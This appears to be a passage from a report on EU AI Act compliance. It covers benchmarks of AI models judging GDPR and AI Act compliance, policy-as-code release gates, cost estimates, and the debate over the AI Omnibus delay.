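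Models have done much worse at finding violations in code. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) collected 1,951 labelled violations from 15 open-source Android apps. The best method for whole files, an AI agent that works in steps, ranked a correct GDPR article first only 17.38% of the time. For single lines, the best model did so 61.60% of the time, compared with 1.86% for a rule-based checker. When a method had to name every article a piece of code violated, the best F1 score, averaged across articles, was 0.0575.

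Newer models probably do better, but the task is difficult partly because code alone may not show whether it is lawful. The same line of code that reads a phone's device ID may be lawful if the app uses the ID for security and unlawful if the app uses it to track people without their consent. A reviewer, human or AI, therefore also needs to see the recorded purpose and the consent screen.

Results were better for documentation. In *AIReg-Bench*, ten models and three legal experts rated each of the 120 fictional excerpts from 1 to 5 for compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was within one point of the experts' median for 113 excerpts. Some models were too lenient; o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts above the experts' median and 1.7% below it. Prompting GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the experts.

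The experts agreed only moderately. For one excerpt about credit scoring, their ratings were 1, 5 and 5, so matching the median doesn't prove that a model is right. Each excerpt also covered a single article, which is easier to judge than a full set of documents that may contradict each other.

### What practitioners would delegate

Lai and colleagues asked their 15 respondents which tasks they would give to AI agents:

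| Task | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Drafting and structuring requirements | 12 |
| Generating test cases and acceptance criteria | 10 |
| Documentation and traceability | 9 |
| Mapping AI Act duties to requirements | 6 |

Most respondents would tolerate an error rate of no more than 10%, and eight wanted a person to approve every result. The error rates in the tracing and extraction studies were higher than that, although newer models may have narrowed the gap. Respondents were most willing to delegate drafting, where an engineer can correct a bad sentence in a minute. A mistake in legal mapping is harder to spot because the reviewer has to know what is missing.

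### Rules that a build pipeline can enforce

*Policy-as-code* means writing a rule in a form that software can evaluate. The pipeline collects facts about a release, such as test results and version numbers, in a structured file. A program such as Open Policy Agent checks the file against the rules and returns a pass or a fail. A *gate* is a step that stops the release if the check fails. For the ranking tool, a rule could block any version whose lower bound for recall is below 0.90 or whose test report is unsigned.

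Paul and Nandy wrote 43 such checks for Articles 8 to 15. Each runs before deployment, at deployment or while the system is in use, and stores its result under the article it concerns. On their financial advice chatbot, the checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. The checks added about 45 minutes to each release.

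These savings come from one system, and Paul and Nandy don't report how long the checks took to write or how many false alarms they raised. The checks also depend on the researchers' reading of the law. For example, the chatbot's operator reviewed 50 of 12,000 answers a day, which one check flagged as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. But if 5% of all answers are bad, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, so 50 is only slightly short. A sample of about 180 would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad answers from 5% to 10%. The gate applies whichever definition of a quality drop its developers chose, so they also need to record why they chose it.

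For most duties, the pipeline can check a fact, but someone still has to make a judgement:

| Duty | What the pipeline can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection by default | The form contains only approved fields | Whether each field is necessary |
| Risk management | Every remaining risk has a rating, reasons and an approver | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Technical documentation | No part is empty, and version numbers match | Whether the reasons are sound |
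| Logging | Required events appear, without CV text | Whether an investigator could use them |
| Human oversight | An override survives a new ranking | Whether recruiters notice errors |
| Accuracy | Recall meets the threshold | Whether the threshold and test applicants are appropriate |

Paul and Nandy leave classification, quality management, the conformity assessment procedure and registration outside the pipeline. They also warn that a pass shows only that the encoded criteria were met. For instance, a gate can require a signature on the risk register, but a manager can sign without reading it.

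Evidence from long-term use is scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit records and automated controls for AI. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them over long periods in real operation. The studies covered human oversight less than audit and compliance, probably because oversight is harder to turn into a technical control.

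### What compliance costs

Published estimates of the cost are old and measure different things. *AIReg-Bench* cites three from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. One puts a compliance assessment at up to two and a half days of work, another at €7,500 per system, and the third at up to 17% of the cost of an AI project. The last two are hard to reconcile for a product like the ranking tool, because €7,500 is 17% of a project costing only about €44,000.

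The €7,500 is plausible for an assessment alone. At an assumed €100 an hour, the 72-hour audit of Paul and Nandy's chatbot would cost €7,200. That audit only found the problems, and the operator still had to test the chatbot against attacks, document its training data and organise human review.

Much of the disagreement concerns the quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation defends including it in a cost estimate and says it costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Both can be right about different companies. As an illustration, spending €300,000 on a new system would take 0.75% of the software company's €40 million turnover, but 30% of the turnover of a start-up with €1 million.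 A medical device manufacturer may already have most of what it needs.

The savings from simplification are forecasts too. Eunews (2025) reported estimated savings of at least €225 million a year from measures for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a figure of up to €5 billion for the whole digital package, which is little help in estimating savings from changes to the AI Act alone.

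### Whether the Act demands too much

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and imposes too many demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the AI Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says it mainly gave companies more time. On this view, the software company will face almost the same burden in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026.

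Others worry that the Omnibus removes protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the Commission's proposal to drop companies' duty to ensure AI literacy as one of the most controversial changes, though the final law kept a weaker duty. It also reports that EU data protection authorities feared they would be less involved in supervising personal data in EU-level sandboxes. The delay also leaves job applicants with less protection. An employer that receives 20,000 applications a year will rank almost 27,000 during the 16-month delay. The GDPR protects those applicants, but it doesn't require the tool's provider to measure how many qualified people the tool misses.

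*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the European Parliament, separates administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. A shorter documentation form is mostly administrative simplification, whereas postponing the tests changes the safeguards.

Raposo's complaint is most persuasive for fixed costs, such as a quality management system in a small company with one product, and weaker for the tests. A company that sells a ranking tool without knowing how many qualified applicants the tool misses has saved money at those applicants' expense, and its customers would also want to know the figure.

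Nobody can settle the argument with actual costs yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. The teams that Lai and colleagues surveyed were short of staff time and usable test data, and the later deadline won't fix either shortage unless managers pay for more of both.
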